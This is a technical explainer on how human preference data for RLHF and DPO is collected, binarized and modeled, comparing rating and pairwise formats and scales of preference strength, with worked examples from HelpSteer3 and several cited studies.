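# Preference strength, ties and noise flags in human preference data

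## What a preference record holds and how a model learns from it

Preference data are records of what people think of a language model's answers. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers then train a model on many thousands of these judgments, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect the judgments because no program can check much of what makes an answer good, such as the pace of a story, and because people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this training as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

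A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks the better response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Annotators often know more than the label records. They may find one response only slightly better (preference strength) or neither better (a tie). Whoever manages the data may also add a noise flag to mark a label as possibly wrong or unclear. Much of this information usually never reaches the model.

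### From the screen to the stored pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, with judgments from more than 6,400 annotators. Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses from different models and chose one of seven options. Six said which response was better and whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and the seventh said that neither response was valid. The dataset codes the six preferences as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where −3 means Response 1 is much better and 3 means Response 2 is much better. Annotators could not rate two valid responses as equal. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice.

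The dataset's documentation, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, includes one such record in full. A user asks for a JavaScript program that reverses the order of the words in a line of text, reverses the letters in each word, then inserts the first letter of each word between each pair of letters. Response 1 does all of this, though it uses the first letter of the already reversed word, so "cat" becomes "ttatc". Response 2 does both reversals, but then only detaches each word's first letter and reattaches it, so it inserts nothing. One annotator rated Response 1 "slightly better" (−1), commenting that it needed some improvements but came closer to the expected result. Two others answered −3 and −2.

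The stored record has seven fields: the domain ("code"), the programming language, the conversation so far, each of the two responses, a list of the individual scores with their written reasons, and an overall preference. In this record, the overall preference is −2, the average of the three scores. Before storing a record, Wang and colleagues gathered three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number.

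NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) converts the record for a training library and uses only the sign of the overall preference. Response 1 becomes the chosen response if the number is negative and the rejected one if it is positive. The output has three fields, which hold the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. If the overall preference is 0, the code puts Response 1 in both response fields and logs a warning. The model learns nothing from such a pair, because no change to it can separate the scores of two identical texts. Wang and colleagues left the zeros out when they trained their own reward models.

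This reduction is called binarizing. For the JavaScript record, it discards the −2, the spread from −1 to −3, the three written reasons and the fact that three people judged the pair. A pair that one person hesitantly marked "slightly better" would end up in the same form. Lambert calls binarizing the most common practice, and notes that even early work with an eight-point scale reduced the answers to a binary signal before training a reward model. Training software now generally expects data in this form. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation specifies a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes a format with a rank for each response, which gives their order but not how far apart they are.

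Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternative on the screen, so both may be correct or both wrong. In another record that NVIDIA prints, the user asked for one comparison sign in a program to be changed. Response 1 reprinted the whole program with the change, and Response 2 gave only the altered line. All three annotators preferred Response 1, with a score of −2, although one of them described Response 2 as "technically correct".

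### From the pair to a score

A model cannot learn from "better" until something turns it into a number. The standard device is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of the scores:

```
P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = σ(r1 − r2)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the two responses, r1 and r2 are their scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher has a probability of about 0.73, and one that scores 3 points higher has a probability of about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score has no effect on it, and a score on its own has no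 meaning.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, they adjust the network to make this loss small, on average over the dataset:

```
loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )
```

The quantity in the outer brackets is the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 2.13 at a gap of −2. The loss never reaches zero, so training on a pair always pushes its two scores further apart, but more weakly as the gap grows. The formula does not include how much better the annotator thought the chosen response was.

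In classic RLHF the reward model then serves as the target for a second stage. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the same language model before this stage. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution. For any reward r, the policy (the language model seen as a distribution over responses) that best balances reward against drift is

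```
π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)
```

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

```
r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

Z(x) is expensive to estimate, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is the implied reward, β times the log ratio of policy to reference model. Putting it into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

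```
loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) )
             − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )
```

Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how much weight each pair gets during training. The weight is σ of the rejected response's implied reward minus the chosen one's, so it is large when the model has the order wrong and shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises above the rejected one's. If training starts from the reference model, every implied reward is 0 and every pair starts with a weight of one half, whether annotators found the choice obvious or nearly even. The loss doesn't specify whether the reward gap should widen by raising the chosen response's likelihood or lowering the rejected one's. According to Hugging Face, DPO in practice typically widens it mainly by lowering the rejected response's likelihood.

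### Why a hard label is a strong claim

A hard label is 0 or 1, while a soft label is a probability such as 0.7. Both losses above take hard labels. To see what that commits the model to, let g be the true probability that a person from the annotator population prefers the chosen response. Under the Bradley-Terry model the true reward gap is then log(g/(1−g)). Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives the ratio that perfect training would reach:

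```
π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) = π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) · (g / (1−g))^(1/β)
```

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this for both DPO and RLHF. The exponent 1/β makes the result very sensitive to g. The table shows results for β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.1 in summarization experiments.

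| True probability g | Ideal reward gap | Factor on the reference ratio, β = 0.1 | Factor, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | about 58 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | about 4,800 | about 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | about 3.5 billion | 81 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At g = 0.5 the ideal policy has the same ratio as the reference model, which is how Chen, Yang and colleagues explain why near-tied pairs keep a model close to its reference. (Their printed formula for the ideal reward gap has an extra factor of β. Solving the ratio above for the gap gives log(g/(1−g)) without it.) A pair whose true g was 1 would justify an unlimited preference. Treating hard labels as true probabilities puts every pair in the last row, where g = 1.

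One vote does not show that g is 1. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against this reading and recommend estimating g better, for instance by collecting more votes. They add that in 2024 the vast majority of datasets either used a single rater per pair or published only the combined label, so users could not recover g from them.

Hard labels can teach a model how strong a preference is if each label is one randomly drawn annotator's vote. Across many similar pairs, the minority vote then appears about as often as it does in the annotator population, so the loss is lowest at the correct reward gap between the two responses. This requires enough similar pairs and a model that does not memorize individual ones. It works less well when each label is a majority vote. A response that 60% of people prefer wins a majority of five annotators about 68% of the time, so the labels overstate the preference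 before training begins.

Real models do not reach the factors in the table either. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured how often four open models of the time gave the chosen response at least as high a likelihood as the rejected one. The models did so for 40 to 42% of pairs, against a median of 93 to 99% for the ideal policy. Length explains part of the shortfall, because longer texts have lower likelihoods and chosen responses tend to be longer, but correcting for length raised the figures only to 53 or 54%. The main cause, in their analysis, is that DPO rarely reverses the order when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly. If the rejected response is 1,000 times likelier under the reference model, then with g = 0.6 and β = 0.1 even perfect training improves the ratio only 58-fold, and the rejected response is still about 17 times likelier. The table is therefore best read as showing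 the target set by the label, which can be very far from the result of a training run.

### Small difference, disagreement, mistake

Suppose three of five annotators prefer Response 1. At least three quite different causes can produce that vote, and the binary label is the same for all of them.

The two responses may be almost equally good. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT offered him, in which the two responses have nearly the same content. People forced to choose between such responses will split more or less at random, and the model should learn a small reward gap or none. The developers of Llama 3, whom Chen, Yang and colleagues quote, excluded such pairs from DPO training.

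Votes can also split when the responses differ plainly but people want different things. The JavaScript prompt is an example. In a separate part of the dataset, annotators commented on each response by itself. One faulted Response 1 for inserting the first letter of the reversed word. Another judged the code fully correct because the prompt didn't specify which first letter it meant. Each may hold that view firmly. More votes would measure the split better but would not remove it, and a reward gap near zero would not describe either annotator's view.

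An annotator may also have made a mistake. In another comment on Response 1, an annotator complains that the program fails to reverse the words and the letters, but the code does both. In this case there is a label the annotator would have given after reading carefully, so it makes sense to recover that label or drop the vote.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent these distinctions because it uses only g. A large fitted gap can therefore result from agreement among annotators rather than from strong preferences. If every annotator finds Response 1 slightly better, g is close to 1 and the fitted gap is very large, although no annotator thought the difference was large.

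HelpSteer3's overall preference scores can hide disagreement between annotators. NVIDIA's documentation describes a score of 0 as meaning that two responses are about equally good, but annotators couldn't choose 0 because it isn't on the scale. Since the filter removes scores more than two points apart, a 0 can only come from a two-to-one split between −1 and +1, where annotators each saw a slight difference but disagreed about which response was better. If five annotators gave scores of −2, −2, −2, 2 and 2, the filter would remove the two positive scores as outliers, and the dataset would record a unanimous −2. Wang and colleagues say that in the pairs they dropped over large disagreement, either the task was too subjective or the annotators had missed something important, which doesn't separate differences of opinion from mistakes.

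Stated preference strength is useful, but it is an imperfect measure of the difference in quality between responses. Two firms supplied labels for HelpSteer3, and annotators from one said "slightly better" far more often than those from the other. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the firm's training or easier prompts caused this.

How much of this a dataset can distinguish depends on choices that a team makes in roughly the following order. The team first decides whether annotators rate each response or compare two, then whether to ask how strong the preference is and whether to allow ties. It also has to check for bias introduced by the annotation screen and the instructions. Once it has several answers per pair, it chooses how to combine them and which pairs to flag as doubtful. It then decides whether the loss should use preference strength, whether to replace the Bradley-Terry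 model with one that gives ties a probability, and how to correct or remove labels that may favor the wrong response. Finally, it tests whether changing any of these choices altered what the model learned.

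## Choosing between rating each response and comparing two

A team can have annotators rate each response on its own, for example from 1 to 7, instead of asking which of two responses is better. It can still train a reward model or use DPO on pairs by treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one. But an annotator who compared the two directly might have chosen differently, so it matters how often ratings and direct comparisons agree, and which to trust when they differ.

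### Converting between ratings, rankings and pairs

Ratings can be turned into preference pairs by comparing scores. If Response A scores 5 and Response B scores 4, A becomes the chosen response. Developers do this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. The method is cheap because each rating can be used in several pairs, so five rated responses yield ten pairs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each of which they ran in both orders.

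A rating can be thought of as the sum of the response's quality q, the annotator's general leniency b and a random error e. The difference between two ratings s1 and s2 is then

```
same annotator for both:         s1 − s2 = (q1 − q2) + (e1 − e2)
a different annotator for each:  s1 − s2 = (q1 − q2) + (b1 − b2) + (e1 − e2)
```

Subtracting one response's rating from the other's cancels a rater's leniency only if the same person rated both. Random errors in the individual ratings don't cancel in either case. If these errors are independent and have the same variance, the difference has twice the error variance of a single rating, so a one-point lead may be mostly noise.

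Subtraction also loses information. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same difference as scores of 2 and 1, although both responses in the second pair are poor. Equal scores produce no winner, so the usual pairwise loss cannot use those pairs, which made up 57.4% of Bansal and colleagues' GPT-3.5 data. Some tied responses may differ by less than one step of the scale, since people often preferred one of two equally rated responses in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset.

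Rankings can also be converted into pairwise comparisons. If an annotator orders K responses from best to worst without ties, the ranking gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and five give 10. OpenAI used this conversion for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained to follow instructions. Ten pairs from one ranking carry less information than ten separate comparisons could, because five responses have 120 possible orders, or just under 7 bits, while ten independent binary labels can hold 10 bits. A single mistake can also reverse several pairs. An annotator who accidentally puts the best of five responses last reverses four of the ten.

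A ranking can also hide inconsistent judgments. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but an ordered list can't record that. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models compare responses from UltraFeedback and found such inconsistencies in 7.6% and 10.8% of samples. They also had the models judge three responses at once, then replaced one of the three. This reversed the order of the other two in 7 to 17% of samples, so a pair taken from a ranking can depend on which other responses the judge saw. The study tested only AI judges, so rates for people may differ.

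Best-worst scaling is a compromise between comparing pairs and ranking every item. The annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) notes that these two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

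The Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores, but the scores are only relative, so no number of comparisons can show that a response is good enough to give to a user.

### How often ratings and comparisons agree

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the two formats produce the same preferences. They took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time. Crowd workers either rated each response alone from 1 to 7 or saw the pair and chose Response 1, Response 2 or "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Both groups received the same guidance to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers for the analysis. GPT-3.5 rated and compared another 42,000 pairs.

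The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of the human pairs and 42% of the GPT-3.5 pairs. Bansal and colleagues call this an inconsistency problem affecting about 60% of the data. The full human results, as percentages of all pairs, give a less dramatic picture:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: Response 1 wins | Comparison: Response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
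| Ratings: Response 1 wins | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: Response 2 wins | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Only the 7.8% and the 6.4% are contradictions, in which one format favors Response 1 and the other Response 2. Most of the mismatch comes from pairs that tie in one format and have a winner in the other. Regrouping the cells for both kinds of annotator gives:

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
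| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Agreement where both formats name a winner | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Overall agreement expected by chance | about 33% | about 38% |
| Kappa | about 0.11 | about 0.06 |

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For people, kappa is (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331), or 0.11. Overall agreement is therefore weak, even though outright reversals are fairly rare. Among cases where both formats name a winner, chance agreement is 50% and kappa rises to about 0.32.

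Ties arise differently in the two formats, which explains some of the mismatch. Ratings tie when two responses get the same score. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, which left few distinct scores to separate them. To record a tie in a comparison, a worker had to choose an option whose label discouraged its use. GPT-3.5 had no tie option when comparing. Bansal and colleagues asked it twice, with the responses in swapped order, and recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed. The 47.1% of its comparisons recorded as "equal" therefore measure how sensitive it was to order, and are weak evidence of whether it found the responses equally good.

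A larger problem with the human result is that no worker used both formats. Thirteen workers rated each response and another thirteen compared two, so the mismatch includes ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of the format.

Bansal and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on how much of the 60% mismatch between formats is ordinary disagreement between people. Within the comparison format, they tested a fourth worker's answer against the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the human table by the same rule gives 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45.0). By this measure, switching formats caused no more disagreement than switching people. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a single worker's answer is noisier than a combined one. Two combined answers in the same format would probably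 agree more than 62.7% of the time, so the format may still have a real effect, but the 60% mismatch doesn't measure its size.

People are also not very consistent when they repeat the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated some of their comparisons in a second session and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. This is close to the 65.8% agreement between formats when both produced a winner, but the two figures come from different kinds of responses, and 75 cases give only a rough estimate.

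Bansal and colleagues also tried a format between the two, in which annotators saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the solo ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, even though both formats used the same scale. Seeing two responses together may change how people score them, or most of the disagreement may be noise, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

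Mismatches were more common when responses were close. The average rating gap was 1.58 points where both formats named the same winner and 1.28 where they named opposite winners. Some mismatches, though, look like a change in what people paid attention to. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about "peeling" that met a long list of rules, and neither response contained a blank. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred Response 2, and one of them called Response 1 "kind of boring in comparison". Three other workers rated Response 2 at 2, 1 and 2, listing the rules it broke, and gave Response 1 scores of 4, 4 and 5. It seems plausible that the raters judged each response against the instructions, while the comparers judged the two against each other. This shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern, with raters favoring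 dense responses and comparers favoring accuracy.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three professional translators judged each item in every format. In one format they saw a single translation and marked its errors, and the type and severity of those errors determined its score. In another they saw two translations and said which was better, with an option for "about the same". The two formats gave the same result for 55.4% of pairs, averaged over Chinese to English and English to German, so they were not interchangeable even when the same people used them.

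Two features of the study probably lowered the agreement. The translators marked single translations in 2023 and made the comparisons in 2024, so their standards may have shifted. Song and colleagues also chose translation systems of similar quality, which made the judgments hard.

Their tie rates show the opposite pattern from Bansal and colleagues'. Error scores tied for about 7% of pairs, and direct comparisons tied for 16 to 19%. The number of ties a rating format produces depends heavily on how fine its scale is. Two translations rarely get the same score when it is built from many weighted errors, but two responses often get the same rating on a seven-point scale.

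*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test of whether direct comparisons and comparisons derived from ratings give the same win probabilities for every pair of items. The test does not assume Bradley-Terry or any other model of choice. On real crowdsourced data, it found a statistically significant difference. This is evidence against treating converted ratings as a substitute for direct comparisons, although the difference may be small.

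### Which format gives more reliable answers

Agreement between formats doesn't show which is better. Researchers usually can't check annotators' answers against a true preference, so they check whether repeated annotation gives the same result.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers rated how positive or negative each term was on a nine-point scale, with twenty ratings per term. For best-worst scaling, workers picked the most positive and most negative of four terms at a time, with the same total number of annotations. Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split each set of annotations in half, scored the terms from each half, and measured how well the two rankings correlated. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling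 reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations.

The gap was much wider for difficult items, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. When the same worker rated a term twice, minutes to days apart, the score changed in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points.

This result may not carry over to language model responses. Four words take seconds to read, while four long responses take many minutes and are hard to keep in mind together. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also compared the methods at equal numbers of annotations without measuring effort, and each best-worst annotation may take more work because it involves four items and two choices.

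A score from 0 to 100 can carry far more information than a choice between two responses, but comparing is still the better choice if its noise is low enough. Converting existing scores into comparisons cannot add information. However, as *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) explains, a person who compares directly gives a new answer with its own amount of noise. In the paper's experiments across a variety of tasks, individual ratings were often much noisier than individual comparisons.

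How low depends on what an answer costs. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) sets out the problem for a fixed budget of answers with Gaussian noise. A small case shows the trade-off. Suppose two responses are nearly equal in quality, and a team can afford n readings of a response. It can collect n/2 ratings of each response, or n/2 comparisons, each of which takes two readings. Let σ_r be the standard deviation of the noise in one rating and σ_c that of the noise in the difference an annotator perceives when comparing. For large n, the variance of the estimated quality difference is

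```
ratings:      4 · σ_r² / n
comparisons:  π · σ_c² / n
```

Comparing two responses is better than rating each one if the noise variance of a comparison, σ_c², is below about 1.27 · σ_r², where σ_r² is the noise variance of a single rating. If annotators silently rated both responses and subtracted, σ_c² would be 2 · σ_r² and rating would be better. Comparing therefore has to remove more than a third of that variance. If the team pays per answer regardless of reading time, the same budget buys either n ratings or n comparisons. The threshold then doubles to about 2.55 · σ_r², so comparing is better even if it is as noisy as silent subtraction.

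Song and colleagues' study shows one way that seeing two texts together reduces noise. Two translations often contain the same error, and marking it in only one of them creates a difference in score that doesn't reflect quality. For Chinese texts, translators marked shared errors consistently only 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately, compared with 68% when they saw them side by side. For German, the figures were 45% and 79%.

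Even so, simply choosing between translations barely improved agreement between the translators. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. It rose from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Marking errors in both translations side by side raised it more, to 0.251 and 0.359 respectively. Showing texts side by side seems to help most when annotators also have to identify what is wrong with each one.

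All three formats ranked the Chinese-to-English systems identically, and the one reversal for English to German was not statistically significant. Averaging hundreds of judgments can produce a stable ranking of systems even when the formats often differ on individual pairs. Averaging helps less with a preference dataset, because training uses the individual pairs.

### Irrelevant features affect AI comparisons more

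Many teams now use language models as judges, and for them the evidence favors ratings in one important respect, which is the judge's ability to ignore features unrelated to the criterion. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. They recorded which response each judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes.

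After the rewrite, the judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared the responses and about 9% when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Across models and kinds of rewrite, flip rates ranged from 25.5% to 42.5% for comparisons and from 7% to 12% for scores. The larger models did not consistently flip less often.

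A format could resist distraction merely because it is insensitive to quality, as with a judge that gives every response a 6. Tripathi and colleagues' second experiment partly addresses this objection. They wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, then created responses that broke one, two or three of them. Without distractions, both separate scores and comparisons generally identified the response that followed all the rules, most reliably when the other broke several. When they made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two rules. Separate scores stayed about as accurate, so here they resisted distraction while still distinguishing better responses from worse ones.

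When both responses followed every rule, the judges gave them identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases. When comparing the two directly, the judges chose a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed it. Comparing seems to make these models look for a difference, and if the responses are equally good on the stated criterion, any difference they find is irrelevant to it.

This affects leaderboards that rank models by pairwise wins. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and those models climbed sharply when the judge compared answers. The rankings shifted less when the judge scored each answer separately.

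Tripathi and colleagues tested only a few open models and no human annotators, so their result does not show that people should rate rather than compare. Their clearest evidence also comes from rules that a program can check. For qualities such as tone or the pace of a story, there may be no fixed standard to score against, and confident phrasing may be part of what people want.

### The evaluation format can change which model wins

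Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, leaving out the "equal" comparisons. They used GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons because there were too few from humans. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-64. Judges then compared the selected responses with those of davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A tie counted as half a win.

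Training on comparisons appeared to help more than training on ratings only when people also judged by comparing. In that evaluation, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without selection. Selection by the ratings-trained model raised this by 5.3 points, and selection by the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points, respectively.

Bansal and colleagues repeated the test in several other ways. The table shows the comparison-trained version's lead over the ratings-trained one, in percentage points. A negative number means the ratings-trained version did better.

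| Test | Lead when judged by comparison | Lead when judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, human judges | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best-of-64 with a smaller reward model, GPT-3.5 as judge | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted to pairs and the same loss for both | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected responses, GPT-3.5 as judge | +1.3 | −1.0 |

In every row, each kind of training did better when evaluated in its own format. The first two rows used different losses for ratings and comparisons, but the pattern remained in the third row, which used the same loss for both, so the loss alone does not explain it. The amount of data still differed, because more than half of the converted pairs were ties and were dropped.

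With 553 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the −0.7 in the first row is indistinguishable from zero. Training on comparisons had an advantage when human evaluators compared responses, but neither kind of training had a clear advantage when they rated them. The reversal is clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels. A reward model may have learned the peculiarities of GPT-3.5's comparisons, which would raise its win rate when GPT-3.5 compared responses again.

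Counting a tie as half a win also pulls win rates toward 50%. If ratings produce more ties than comparisons do, they will tend to show smaller gains even when judges prefer the same responses, though the extra ties could not reverse a lead.

A team that changes its annotation format and its evaluation format together therefore cannot tell whether the model improved. Evaluating both versions of the model in both formats, as Bansal and colleagues did, at least shows whether the result depends on the format.

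### When to use each format

Comparing two responses is the better default when human annotators' judgments will be used to train a reward model or for DPO. A comparison records which response the annotator prefers, which is the information the loss uses. It also avoids differences in leniency between raters and makes small differences between responses easier to notice. The evidence that comparison is more reliable is strong for short phrases and weaker for translations. For language model responses, Bansal and colleagues' data are inconclusive.

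Ratings are the better choice if a team needs to know whether a response is acceptable on its own, for example to remove pairs in which both responses are bad. They also suit work with many responses per prompt, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, while the number of ratings grows only linearly. Tripathi and colleagues' results favor separate scores when an AI judge applies a checkable standard. If the team converts ratings to pairs, the same annotator should rate both responses, and the team should keep the original scores.

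Asking annotators to compare two responses and also rate each one may take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Most of the time evidently went into reading and deciding, so adding a score for each response should take relatively little longer. Scores given during a comparison are not equivalent to ratings of responses seen alone, as the 58% mismatch in Bansal and colleagues' third format shows, so a dataset should record which kind it contains.

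Ranking several responses at once makes most sense when they are short. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, written up in 2022, in which 360 people each used one of six interfaces to steer a program that summarized news articles or adjusted photographs. Ranking several options took longer per round than choosing between two, but not significantly longer per option. People who rated one option at a time needed more rounds than those who compared two. Ou and colleagues recommend ranking several options and letting people show how far apart they are. However, the interfaces used different optimization algorithms, which may have contributed to the differences, and neither task involved reading several long answers.

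## Asking how strong a preference is

Annotators comparing two responses usually notice whether the difference is large or small, and a graded answer scale can record this with little extra effort. Four influential datasets record it in different ways: those described in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) and NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024).

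| Dataset | What annotators answered | Could they call it even? | What happened to the strength answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | How confident they were that A was better than B, or the reverse, on a nine-point scale | Yes | Researchers used them to select reliable pairs for choosing between reward models |
| Anthropic dialogues | Which response was more helpful (or more harmful), with a graded strength | The dataset contains no ties | Researchers dropped pairs with the weakest answer and ignored strength in the rest |
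| Llama 2 | Which response was better, and whether "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" | No | Meta set a margin in the reward-model loss from them |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Which response was better, and whether "slightly better", "better" or "much better" | No, but they could call both responses invalid | NVIDIA released them, with written reasons |

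OpenAI asked how confident annotators were, and the others asked how large the difference was. The two can differ, since an annotator can be certain that one response is slightly better, or suspect a serious error without being sure. Llama 2's weakest option covers both a tiny difference and doubt, so a reader can't tell from the label which the annotator meant.

Strength answers carry information. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of test pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". Guessing would score 50%. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this on HelpSteer3 without a reward model, by hiding one annotator's answer and checking whether the strength the others stated predicts its direction. When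 the others agreed with each other, the hidden answer matched theirs more often if they had stated stronger preferences. This supports using strength labels, but doesn't show how far apart the steps on the scale are.

### Why the steps of a verbal scale need not be equal

Suppose an annotator perceives a difference d in quality and has private cut-offs t1 and t2:

```
0 < d < t1        "slightly better"
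t1 ≤ d < t2       "better"
d ≥ t2            "much better"
```

Coding these answers as 1, 2 and 3 preserves their order, but so would 1, 2 and 6, because the step from the first answer to the second need not be as large as the step from the second to the third. The top category has no upper limit, so it covers both cases where one response is clearly better and cases where one response is dangerous.

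The numeric codes assigned to the answers can change which preference looks stronger on average. Suppose three annotators answer "slightly", "slightly" and "much" for one pair, and all three answer "better" for another. Coding "slightly", "better" and "much" as 1, 2 and 3 gives averages of 1.67 and 2, so the second preference looks stronger. Coding them as 1, 2 and 6 gives averages of 2.67 and 2, so the first looks stronger.

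Written instructions narrow the cut-offs between strength labels but don't make them exact. In Wang and colleagues' guidelines for HelpSteer3, "better" means a gap of 1 or 2 points in helpfulness and "much better" means a gap of at least 2, so a two-point gap fits both. The guidelines also call for "much better" either when one answer is correct and the other contains a major mistake, or when the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. These cases get the same label even though a developer may care far more about the first.

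In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each response for helpfulness before comparing the two, so the ratings give some idea of how far apart the levels of preference strength are. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that 58% of slight preferences came with a one-point difference in helpfulness, while 93.4% of the strongest came with a difference of three or four points. The correlation between preference strength and helpfulness difference was 0.90. However, the annotators had just given the ratings and may have made their preferences match them. The ratings also come from a five-point scale whose own steps may be unequal, so they cannot show that the steps in preference strength are equal.

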